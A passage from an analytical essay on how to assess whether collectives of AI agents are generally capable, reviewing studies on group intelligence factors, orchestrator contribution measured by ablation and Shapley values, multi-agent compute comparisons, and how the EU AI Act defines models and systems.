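2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
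5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation

PYMNTS reported that OpenAI regarded the scale as a work in progress. Fortune (2024) contrasted it with Google DeepMind's grid, which has no level for organisations, and asked where superintelligence would fit. OpenAI had described superintelligence as more intelligent than all humans together, which would put it well beyond any organisation.

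The top level has two advantages for assessing a collective. A group of agents can't reach it merely by outnumbering a single person. An organisation's work also consists largely of tasks that depend on one another, as when a sales team promises a delivery date that the factory then has to meet, so a group that was good in every domain separately but poor at combining them would fail.

The level is unclear as a measure of breadth, however, because a bakery with five staff and a car manufacturer are both organisations. Most organisations are also specialised, so a system might do all the work of a tax consultancy but be unable to run a school. Such a system would have depth and good coordination but not much generality. To make the level a test of general ability, OpenAI would have to specify which organisations the system must be able to replace, and how many kinds.

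### If everything can join, everything is general

A pool with a perfect router scores as well as its best member in every domain, so adding a member can raise its scores but never lower them. An assessor who keeps adding members will therefore end up with a general system whatever she starts with. A large company can already do most cognitive tasks, either with its own staff or by hiring someone. So can the internet if we include its users, and humanity can do every task that any human can. If all of these count as general, we learn very little about a collective by calling it general.

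The obvious restriction is to exclude people, and it has to cover those who answer questions as well as those who give instructions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy could express part of this in degrees, because it measures how far people direct a system. At grade A.3, a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. At A.4, it handles everything in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the rest, and at A.5 it needs no oversight. But a lawyer who answers a collective's questions doesn't direct it, so the collective could reach A.5 while people supplied much of its knowledge.

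Even with people excluded, an assessor could pool all the world's software into one system. She could prevent this by fixing the list of members before anyone sees the tasks, so that a developer can't add a chemistry agent after reading a chemistry question. This puts marketplaces of agents at a disadvantage, because their main strength is recruiting whichever agents a task requires. For a marketplace, she could instead fix the directory of agents available on a given date and the rule for choosing among them.

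A budget keeps a collective from raising its success rate just by using more agents or making more attempts. In the invented example, the developer could abandon the router and send every task to all three agents. If the agents failed independently and a perfect checker picked out a correct answer whenever there was one, success in chemistry would rise from 75% to 84%, at about three times the cost. More agents and more attempts would raise it further. The time limit stops the collective from building whatever it lacks.

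Finally, the assessor could require the system to respond to new tasks without any help after she hands them over. Someone who uses the internet to answer a legal question does much of the work herself. If she asks a chatbot instead, the chatbot does this work, and the assessor can test the chatbot without counting the rest of the internet as part of the system.

| Candidate | No people | Members fixed in advance | Small budget and short time | Responds to new tasks unaided |
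|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large company | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| The internet and its users | No | No | For simple questions | No |
| Humanity | No | Yes, on a given date | No | No |
| Agents A to D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through A |

Excluding people removes all three troublesome candidates, but not the pool of all software. Requiring an unaided response removes that pool too, because most programs are not connected to one another and nothing would pass the task between them. These two restrictions therefore answer most of the objection. The other restrictions mainly make results repeatable and comparisons fair. Agents A to D satisfy every restriction, but they produce only financial reports, so they would still score as narrow on a test of breadth.

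### Two million agents left to themselves

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, examined how a very large collective responds when nobody organises it. They studied MoltBook, a social media platform with more than two million AI agents. Their own agents, disguised as ordinary participants, posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions in many fields. About 98.4% of the posts received no comments. A correct answer appeared under four posts, and the discussion as a whole reached it on three. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7%. The researchers chose these two as the most capable of the models that commonly power agents on the platform.

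The comparison is less clear for the 35 questions that drew comments. The discussions produced the right answer on three, GPT-5.2 on five and Claude on seven. But when Li and colleagues reran the models on the same questions for another experiment, GPT-5.2 got only three right. With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether the discussions did any worse than a single model.

The failure was clearer on an easier task. Li and colleagues posted 103 school mathematics problems and had their own agents supply the necessary facts in separate comments. Ninety-three of the posts got no outside reply. On the other ten, twelve comments attempted a solution and eleven were correct, so the members could evidently combine information from several sources but rarely did. They did little better in 50 threads that asked them to continue a sequence of numbers. Thirty-five got no response, and only six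 of the 17 comments on the others gave the right next number.

If an assessor scored MoltBook by its best member in each domain, it would look at least as capable as the models that power it. But as a system that receives a task and returns an answer, it can do almost nothing. Nobody had told the agents to answer, though, so they may have known the answers to questions they ignored. The experiment measures what the platform does when left alone, not what the same agents could do under an orchestrator.

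Li and colleagues count a group as collectively intelligent on a task if it does better than its best member. Like the criterion for a patchwork, this excludes a pool that only routes tasks, although such a pool can still have a higher average score across many domains than any of its members.

### A general factor in human groups

So far, a collective has counted as general if it passes in enough domains. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply their number. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 30% to 50% of the differences between people's scores. If the same held for groups, an assessor could give a collective a few tasks and predict how it would do on many more. Otherwise, she would have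 to test it in every domain that mattered.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for such a factor. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, measured each person's intelligence, and had the groups work together for up to five hours. The tasks included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer.

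Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28. The first factor explained 43% of the variation and the next only 18%. To see what the 43% means, suppose there are *k* tasks and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The first factor's share of the variation is then

[1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*] ÷ *k*

With five tasks and a correlation of 0.28, the formula gives 42%, close to the reported 43%. It would still give 20% if the tasks were unrelated, so a share of 43% reflects a real but modest tendency for scores to correlate. Woolley and colleagues also calculated how large a factor chance might produce, and their threshold for five tasks corresponds to about 28%.

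Each group's score on the factor predicted its result at draughts (correlation 0.52). Neither the average intelligence of its members (0.18) nor the intelligence of its most intelligent member (0.13) was a significant predictor. In a second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, the first factor explained 44% of the variance in scores. The final task in that study was architectural design. Intelligence predicted the results of 63 people who did this task alone (0.33), but the average intelligence of a group's members again did not significantly predict the group's result.

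Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on the factor, and groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes scored higher. Groups with more women also scored higher, mostly because the women in the sample were better at reading emotions. However, the eye test may be a weak measure. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research which found that many people score near the test's maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

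If these results hold up, they support treating a group as a unit with an ability of its own, since the abilities of its members don't predict its performance well. But the evidence against a role for individual intelligence is weaker than it looks. With only 40 groups, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so the first study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

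### Have other researchers found the factor?

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies covering 1,359 groups. Woolley's team and its collaborators had reproduced the collective intelligence factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt had failed partly or completely. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably.

Across eight independent samples, the factor's average correlation with performance on a further task was 0.26, half of what Woolley and colleagues had found for draughts. That accounts for only about 7% of the variation in performance between groups. The correlation for members' average intelligence was lower, at 0.06, but this figure came from only five samples. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance, which did not concern the collective factor, had found an average correlation of 0.28 for members'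 intelligence. It is therefore far from certain that the factor predicts performance better than testing the members does.

Rowe and colleagues also report that Credé and Howardson re-analyzed data from six samples and concluded that the data did not support a factor explaining much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. The percentage of variation a factor explains can also be misleading. In another sample in the review, which used three tasks, the first factor explained 33% of the variation, exactly what three unrelated tasks would produce.

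The strongest reply is a meta-analysis by Woolley's own team, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The way a group worked together was the best predictor of that factor, ahead of the members' individual skill. With so many groups, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the analysis included only the team's own studies, which used a single set of online tests, and left out published work that mostly disagreed.

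*High-performing teams* also describes two results that could explain the disagreement. Bates and Gupta found that the members' average intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, which would mean that a general factor exists but mostly reflects how clever the members are. Graf-Drasch and colleagues found a single factor only on well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and arithmetic. On tasks involving planning, conflict or creativity, performance split into several dimensions. Rowe, Hattie and Munro then tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted their data better than one. The two factors resembled the distinction psychologists draw between reasoning and acquired knowledge, but 29 groups is a very small sample for deciding how many factors there are.

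This matters for assessors of AI because much of the work people want from collectives is poorly structured. If Graf-Drasch and colleagues are right, a group's success at puzzles is a poor guide to how well it will plan a product or settle a dispute. Even on the most favourable view, a short battery of tasks leaves most of a group's performance on a new task unexplained, so it can't replace testing the group in each domain.

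### Looking for the factor in AI

The general factor explains much more of the variation in performance among individual language models than among people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and cites an earlier analysis of 591 models that found 66%.

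Part of the reason is that later models are generally better at everything than earlier ones, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. Models also learn from much the same text, and developers train them with known benchmarks in mind. Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of time by analysing periods separately, using four benchmarks. The first factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. The drop would fit a shift towards specialisation as developers began to train models for reasoning, but he accepts that four models are too few to confirm it.

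Researchers studying groups of agents have mostly asked whether interaction improves their answers. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) simulated a social network of 100 agents and gave them two kinds of task. In one, they estimated quantities for which the World Bank publishes true values. In the other, they chose between two candidates. All the agents knew eight facts favouring the weaker candidate, but the facts favouring the better one were scattered among them, so they had to pool what they knew to choose well.

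Unlike the agents on MoltBook, these agents did respond. In an average run, eight task announcements drew about 35 direct replies, and 38 of the 100 agents took part. But their private estimates of the World Bank figures hardly changed after the discussion, so the measure could not distinguish between experimental conditions. Discussing a question evidently doesn't guarantee that agents learn from one another.

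Neither experiment can settle whether AI collectives have a general factor, because a factor analysis needs many groups and a varied set of tasks. Li and colleagues tested one society, and the simulated network had only two kinds of task.

The pool of three specialists suggests that the answer would depend on which collectives the researchers chose. If they built a hundred pools with the same specialists but different routers, they would find a strong general factor, because a worse router would lower scores in all four domains. If they kept the router and varied the quality of each specialist independently, the factor would be weak, because a better chemist would improve only the chemistry score. Varying the base model that all the specialists share would probably make the factor strong again.

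A strong factor among AI collectives would therefore be evidence that some shared component affects their performance in many domains, but not that any of them is broad. A hundred collectives could fail in every domain, some by a wide margin and some by a small one, and the first factor could still explain 90% of the variance in their scores.

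## Does the model that directs the others supply most of the generality?

If one shared component affects a collective's performance in every domain, the obvious candidate is the orchestrator. In the financial-report example, agent A divides up the work, judges the results, and changes the plan when a filing turns out to be missing. If A runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable available, a sceptic could say that the collective is just that model with elaborate tools, and that calling it a "patchwork" overstates what the other agents contribute.

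The orchestrator plausibly supplies most of the generality, because it receives an unfamiliar task first and has to work out what kind of problem it is. It then divides the task into jobs the helpers can already do, so a helper that only extracts tables from filings doesn't need broad abilities.

There are good reasons to doubt that the directing model supplies most of the generality. A helper may have a skill that the directing model lacks and that better delegation would not supply. For example, a chatbot that relays Stockfish's moves relies on Stockfish's skill at chess. The orchestrator may also be the weakest model in the collective or a program that follows fixed rules, and some collectives have no orchestrator. These objections all concern what would happen if the components were different, so an assessor can test them by changing the components.

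### Measuring the orchestrator's share

A hypothetical collective has an orchestrator and two specialists. An assessor scores it out of 100 on a broad test, then scores the smaller combinations of its members.

| Members present | Score |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 40 |
| Orchestrator and either specialist | 60 |
| Orchestrator and both specialists | 80 |
| Specialists without the orchestrator | 0 |

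The simplest way to measure a component's contribution is ablation, which means removing the component and seeing how far performance falls. Removing the orchestrator lowers the score by 80 points, and removing one specialist lowers it by 20. These losses add up to 120, although the collective only scored 80, because the 20 points that the orchestrator and a specialist can only earn together are counted in both losses.

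The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this double counting. Imagine that the members join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the rise in the score when it arrives:

credit of *i* = average over all orders of (score just after *i* joins − score just before)

The orchestrator is equally likely to join first, second or third, and adds 40, 60 or 80 points accordingly, so its Shapley value is 60. A specialist adds 20 points if it joins after the orchestrator and nothing if it joins before, so its value is 10. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) explain the appeal of dividing credit among language-model agents this way. The credits add up to the total score, members that contribute equally get equal credit, and a member that never changes the result gets none. A member that makes the group worse gets negative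 credit.

Substitution means replacing a component with another that fills the same role. In the invented case, replacing the orchestrator with a weaker one lowers the score from 80 to 50. The assessor then restores the original orchestrator and replaces both specialists with copies of the orchestrator's model, giving the copies the specialists' tools. This lowers the score only from 80 to 78.

| Measurement | Result | Question it answers |
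|---|---|---|
| Remove the orchestrator | Loss of 80 | What happens if it fails and nothing replaces it? |
| Shapley value of the orchestrator | 60 of the 80 points | How should the members share the credit? |
| Use a weaker orchestrator | Loss of 30 | How much does the quality of the directing model matter? |
| Replace the specialists with copies of the orchestrator's model | Loss of 2 | Do the specialists' models add anything that the orchestrator's model lacks? |

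The copies test bears most directly on the sceptic's claim because only it changes the models that do the specialist work while keeping every role and tool in place. Ablation measures whether a component is indispensable, so a simple program that passed messages between the specialists would also be credited with all 80 points if nothing worked without it. The test with a weaker orchestrator shows that good direction is valuable, but this could be true even if the specialists had rare skills. The loss of 2 points in the copies test suggests that the sceptic is largely right about this collective.

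If the test covers ten domains equally, a 2-point drop in the overall score could come from a 20-point drop in one domain, so the assessor should compare the scores domain by domain.

The copies also have their own context windows and use additional computation, so the test doesn't show that one agent could do the work. To test that, the assessor has to give a single agent all the tools and the collective's whole budget. Suppose this agent scores 70.

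| Who does the work | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone, without the specialists' tools | 40 | – |
| One agent with all the tools and the whole budget | 70 | 30, from tools and budget |
| Orchestrator directing copies of its own model | 78 | 8, from dividing the work |
| Orchestrator directing the specialists | 80 | 2, from the specialists' own models |

Shapley values don't separate these sources, and they also depend on how the assessor divides the collective into members. Suppose she lists the orchestrator's model and its harness separately, and neither can do anything without the other. The model's value then falls from 60 to about 33, less than half of the total, although the collective hasn't changed. The values also depend on the choice of score. If she only records whether the collective reaches a pass mark of 70, it passes only when all three original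 members are present, so each gets a third of the credit. The orchestrator then doesn't supply most of the generality, even though it does when she uses the average score.

### Ablation and substitution in real collectives

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, compared these methods on collectives whose agents all ran on GPT-5.4 but had different instructions and tools. They used four arrangements from Kim and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), two of which had an orchestrator. For substitution, they switched one or more agents to GPT-OSS-120B but kept those agents' roles, instructions and tools.

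To see whether a few agents received most of the credit, they computed each agent's share *p* of the total, ignoring whether its effect was positive or negative, and then the normalised entropy of the *n* shares:

−(sum of *p* × log *p*) ÷ log *n*

The result is 1 if every agent has the same share and 0 if one agent has the whole share. The figures below use Shapley values from PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on Minecraft.

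| Arrangement | Removing agents | Replacing their models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | 0.724 | 0.711 |
| Every agent shares findings with every other | 0.713 | 0.469 |
| Workers communicate only with an orchestrator | 0.580 | 0.929 |
| Workers communicate with an orchestrator and each other | 0.599 | 0.817 |

The third arrangement has six agents, including the orchestrator. If five of them had equal shares, 0.580 would correspond to a share of about 72% for the sixth, and 0.929 to about 38%. Lu and colleagues conclude that removal concentrates credit on structurally indispensable roles such as the orchestrator, while replacement spreads it more widely. Much of the orchestrator's apparent importance therefore comes from its position, which a different model can also fill.

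The result is limited evidence about directing models. The substitute, GPT-OSS-120B, is capable, and a much weaker one might have shown that the orchestrator's model mattered a great deal. Replacement also concentrated credit strongly in a few agents in the second arrangement, which has no orchestrator, so some agents can matter more than the rest without directing them.

An agent other than the orchestrator can be indispensable. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, collectives without the agent called Coder scored little or nothing. On WorkBench, which tests office tasks, two agents had the same role and the second added nothing, so each looked useless when it alone was removed. Shapley values reveal what such agents contribute because they also account for smaller groups with only one of the two. Some agents lowered performance, and removing a single agent raised success on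 WorkBench by up to 3.5 percentage points.

These experiments take many runs, since a collective of six agents has 63 possible non-empty groups. Lu and colleagues tried a method on PlanCraft that needs much less computation, asking language models to read a transcript and estimate what would have happened without a given agent. The models' predictions disagreed with the actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly by predicting success where the reduced group failed.

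Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to rerunning the collective at all, because removing an agent changes the text that later agents see, and the new run may differ for reasons unrelated to the missing contribution. They instead trace each scored part of the final answer back to the agents that introduced, rewrote or combined the information behind it. On a medical question-answering system with three agents, their ranking largely agreed with one from ordinary Shapley values (a rank correlation of 0.814) and required 85.7% fewer model calls.

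Tracing shows which component did the work in a particular run. It can distinguish an orchestrator that solved the problem from one that forwarded a specialist's solution, which ablation can't do. But it doesn't show whether the orchestrator's model could have solved the problem if asked, so it complements the copies test but can't replace it. Tracing also relies on a language model to identify where information came from.

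### Varying the orchestrator and the workers separately

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the orchestrator and the agents it directed independently. The agents were a web searcher, a coder and a file reader, which could not communicate with one another. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, with sizes given in billions (B) of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The scores below are percentages on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, and all use an 8B orchestrator.

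| Size of the workers | Orchestrator answers without reasoning first | Orchestrator reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.9 | 23.0 |
| 8B | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| 32B | 13.3 | 23.6 |

When the orchestrator reasoned before acting, making the workers almost 19 times larger raised the score by 0.6 points. Letting only the 8B workers reason raised the score from 12.7 to 15.8, a much smaller gain than from letting only the orchestrator reason. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning limits these collectives more than execution does.

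They also attribute performance to the orchestrator's "capacity", but the evidence is weaker if capacity means size. When the workers were 8B models and every component used reasoning, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8 and a 32B one scored 21.2. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign here that a bigger orchestrator helps. The way the orchestrator works seems to matter more in this case than its size.

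The workers in this experiment mostly operate tools. A small model can query a search engine, and using a larger one doesn't improve the search engine. These conditions should favour the sceptic's claim. A harder test would include workers with knowledge that the orchestrator lacks, such as a model trained extensively in chemistry.

*OptAgent* (2026), a study of AI for managing buildings, paired five levels of orchestrator with five levels of specialist. Across all 25 pairs, accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator, and a strong orchestrator achieved nearly the best results even with small specialists. However, the levels don't always correspond to ability. In tasks that needed coordination, the smallest model chose the right tool 57.5% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the second-smallest. The paper calls for tests on more model families and on tasks that require more than structured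 tool use.

An orchestrator can also affect the result through what it tells its workers. *AOrchestra* (2026) kept the workers' model, tools and instructions the same and changed only the background information they received. Workers averaged 86 with no background, 84 with everything the orchestrator had, and 96 when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. The scores for the three difficulty levels don't quite match these averages and suggest a gain closer to eight points, but workers still did better with a selection than with everything. This supports the view that judging what matters is a large part of an orchestrator's contribution.

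Splitting a task sensibly does not guarantee that a team will outperform a single agent. The orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) learned to match its team to the structure of the task, creating more workers as tasks became more complex, but its teams did not always do better than a single agent.

### Did the single agent have equal compute?

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and delegated parts of it to helpers running Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model. On Anthropic's internal test, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. In one example, it found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the list among the helpers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

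The comparison did not hold compute equal. Anthropic estimates that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem. But a single agent could not simply use as many tokens, because its context window would fill up. Giving each helper a separate window is one way around that limit.

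The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both a larger budget and the benefits of dividing the work. Anthropic didn't report the opposite pairing, with Sonnet leading and Opus helping, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain depended on the leader's model. The result does show that a collective can improve greatly without specialists that know more than the leader. If Opus is at least as capable as Sonnet at searching, Opus helpers would probably have done just as well, at a higher price.

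People supplied some of the direction too. Early versions sometimes created 50 helpers for a simple question, or had two helpers repeat the same searches. Anthropic's engineers then wrote rules into the lead agent's instructions, such as using one agent and three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding. If a test replaces the leader's model but keeps these instructions, each model's score will partly reflect the engineers' judgement.

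The experiment by Żywot and colleagues is fairer to the single agent. The single agent and the collective used the 8B model and had the same tools. With reasoning on, the single agent used an average of 19,500 tokens per question, while the collective used at most 11,700.

| Benchmark | One 8B agent with all the tools | 8B orchestrator with 8B workers |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions requiring tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 |
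| GPQA (science questions) | 45.5 | 58.6 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| MuSiQue (questions combining several facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The collective outscored the single agent on all five benchmarks with fewer tokens, though three of the margins are about a point. Extra compute can't explain the larger gains, and neither can specialist models, since every role used the same model. But only the collective had an organised memory. Its orchestrator worked from a short summary of earlier events, while the single agent reread its whole history at every turn. Some of the gain may therefore come from a better harness, which a single agent could also use.

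*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also used one 8B model for every role. After reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, its collective averaged 32.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 27.9 for a single agent trained the same way. The training method gave each worker credit according to how the result changed when that worker's contribution was masked, then calculated the planner's credit from the average of the workers' positive credits. This is a reasonable way to train a planner, but it assumes a link between the planner's merit and the workers' success, so the planner's credit is not a measurement of its contribution.

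Both experiments suggest that several copies of a model can do better than one copy with the same tools. This counts against the view that a collective is just a model with tools. A sceptic could still say that one model supplied all the cognitive ability, and that the division of labour only helped it use that ability.

### Small orchestrators with stronger workers

The sceptic's claim fits less well when the directing model is weaker than its workers. *ToolOrchestra* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes an 8B model trained by reinforcement learning to manage other models and tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. It beat GPT-5 by a wider margin on two other benchmarks at about 30% of the cost.

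NVIDIA's 8B orchestrator almost certainly couldn't have scored 37.1% using only its own knowledge. The 8B collective that Żywot and colleagues built scored no more than 4.5% on the same exam, even with web search and a code interpreter. The scores are only roughly comparable because the two systems differ in training and tools. Still, a gap of more than 30 points is hard to explain unless the models and tools that the orchestrator could call supplied much of the expertise. An assessor who replaced all its workers with copies of the orchestrator should expect the score to fall sharply.

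Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI, a research company, took a similar approach in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. They trained a small language model to choose how other models communicate and to write each one's subtask. They acknowledge that the method relies on expensive language models as workers. Most of the knowledge in such a collective comes from the workers, and the Conductor adds skill at organising them.

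An orchestrator can also follow fixed rules. *ORCH* (2026) describes a deterministic procedure that collects analyses from three models and merges them into one answer. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it answered 73.3% of questions correctly, compared with 56.0% for the best of the three models alone and 51.3% for a majority vote among them. Removing one model lowered the score only to 70.0%, so no single member accounted for most of the gain. But the single models did not have the same amount of compute as ORCH. In another comparison, ORCH beat the best single model by 81.3% to 76.7% but had the highest cost and latency of the systems tested. Merging three analyses may also require a good language model, even if the order of steps is fixed.

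These examples show that the orchestrator doesn't always supply most of the generality. The sceptic could make the broader claim that a collective is its strongest model with tools, whether or not that model directs the others. This would fit ToolOrchestra if its best worker supplied most of the correct answers. ORCH is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it scored far above its strongest member and its score barely fell when one member was removed. None of these papers ran the copies test across a wide range of domains, which would be necessary to assess the claim about generality.

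### Collectives without an orchestrator

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could arise without a central orchestrator, because agents could find one another through directories, ask for help directly or buy the skills they need. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such a market in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*. Four Qwen3 agents with 4B to 32B parameters each proposed a short plan for a task. All four scored the plans, and a formula selected the one with the best balance of expected quality and cost. The agent that wrote the winning plan then did the whole task. In a second version, cheaper agents could revise their plans after seeing similar past plans that had won or lost.

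With this memory, the collective solved 67.3% of search tasks and 61.1% of coding tasks. The 32B agent alone solved 63.8% and 58.4%, at a higher total cost. Alazraki and colleagues then calculated each agent's Shapley value by removing that agent from every role, including scoring plans. The easiest tasks took human experts up to six seconds, and the hardest took between 12.5 minutes and an hour.

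| Tasks | Memory of past auctions | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest coding | No | 23.2% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 28.7% |
| Hardest coding | No | 0.0% | 9.6% | 24.6% | 65.8% |
| Hardest coding | Yes | 9.3% | 26.5% | 33.8% | 30.4% |
| Hardest search | No | 0.0% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Hardest search | Yes | 7.1% | 24.2% | 35.6% | 33.1% |

The agents share the credit almost equally on easy coding tasks because any of them can solve most of these tasks alone. On the hardest coding tasks, the largest agent, a 32B model, gets almost two-thirds of the credit without memory but 30% with it. The scores suggest that this drop overstates how much memory reduced the agent's importance. Working alone, it solved 22.8% of these tasks, while the full collective with memory solved 26.1%, so it achieved about 87% of the collective's result. Its share of the credit can still be low because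 Shapley values divide credit among agents whose abilities overlap.

The auction improved on the best agent partly because the agents made different mistakes. The largest agent sometimes relied on memory when it should have used a tool, or overcomplicated a simple problem, while smaller agents more often used tools and checked their work. But the auction acts as a router, assigning each task to one agent. It shows that agents can allocate work without a leader, but not that they can break down a large task and combine the pieces.

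*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models mathematically how a division of labour might begin without anyone assigning it. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose between "Go" and "Defer". If both go, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that choose at random according to the game's mixed equilibrium average 2.5 each, while agents in pairs that take complementary roles average 4 each.

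Each agent sees a noisy signal of how its own past behaviour compares with its partner's, and takes the leading role if its status seems higher. Acting as leader then raises its status for later encounters. Whether small differences fade or grow into stable roles depends on the strength of this feedback:

loop gain = persistence of identities × agents' cognitive capacity × clarity of the signal × strength of the shared rule

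Roles appear when the gain exceeds 1. A platform's operator could therefore prevent or encourage them by changing how clearly agents can see one another's records. Puelma Touzel connects this to the possibility of general capability emerging suddenly among many limited agents. The model supports part of that idea, since its agents become organised without anyone directing them. But they only learn which of two moves to make, so the model doesn't show whether specialised agents could handle unfamiliar tasks.

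In OpenAI's tests in July 2026, a few of the agents sharing a message board became organisers, so a collective that starts without an orchestrator may soon have several.

### Stronger single models and the patchwork premise

Tomašev and colleagues support the premise that no member of a patchwork is general alone by noting that models have uneven abilities and do poorly on long tasks. They cite time horizons of less than three hours for most models on software engineering. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

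The three-hour figure no longer describes the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. "Most models" may still fall below three hours, but the premise concerns every member of a collective, including the most capable. If even one member is general, the collective is not a patchwork of narrow agents.

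However, a longer time horizon doesn't make a model general. The measurements come mainly from software and related technical work, so they show depth in a limited range of domains. A model could work on a program for 16 hours and still be unable to retain from one week to the next what it learned. The new results therefore remove one of the reasons Tomašev and colleagues gave for the premise, but they don't refute the premise itself. Evidence that a single agent passes in nearly every domain would.

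Stronger models also change which patchworks are likely. Alazraki and colleagues found that their smallest agent reached about 90% of the largest agent's success rate on the simplest tasks, but only about 21% on the most complex. Their largest agent had only 32B parameters, so the gap between a cheap agent and a frontier model could be wider. A collective of cheap, narrow agents may therefore do well on routine work but fail at long, unfamiliar tasks. Its operator could fix this by adding a frontier model, but the collective would then depend heavily on that model, and might no longer be a patchwork if the model is general.

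Suppose that the pass mark for generality is 70 and that, in the invented collective, the single agent with all the tools scores 69. The collective scores 80 and counts as a patchwork AGI, provided that none of its members passes alone. If a new model raises the single agent's score to 75 and the collective's to 85, the collective has improved but is no longer a patchwork under the boundary that gives one agent all the tools, because that agent now passes on its own.

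Separate agents could still be necessary for access to data and services. Greater capability doesn't give a model permission to read a bank's records or use a laboratory's equipment, and the agents with permission may belong to different operators. The copies test removes this advantage by giving the copies the same tools. If the copies score as well as the specialists, the other agents contributed access but no additional cognitive ability, even though the collective could not do the work without them.

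## Which unit do laws and contracts choose, and who can test a system with several operators?

An assessor can score a collective without deciding who is responsible for it, but a law that requires testing or reporting has to assign that duty to someone. Legislators therefore tend to choose units that have an owner. The European Union's AI Act applies its rules on general capability to models. California and New York consider both the model and the size of the company that trained it. Neither approach fits a collective with several operators well.

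### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The Act's definitions are in *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online. Three of them matter here.

| Term | Meaning | Must it be general? |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | A machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions | No |
| General-purpose AI model | A model that displays "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many other products | Yes |
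| General-purpose AI system | An AI system based on a general-purpose AI model and able to serve a variety of purposes | Yes, and so must its model |

The first definition doesn't limit an AI system to one model or one operator, so agents A to D could together be an AI system. But the main duties fall on the provider, whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds a reporting service from the four agents could be its provider. If the agents instead find one another through a directory and work together for an afternoon, the provider is hard to identify.

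The third definition excludes some broad collectives. Fifty narrow specialists behind a router could serve a great variety of purposes, but together they would not be a general-purpose AI system if none of them ran on a general-purpose model.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in its FAQ that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system, because it usually has an interface. The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. They cover each agent, but they don't settle whether four cooperating agents are one system or four.

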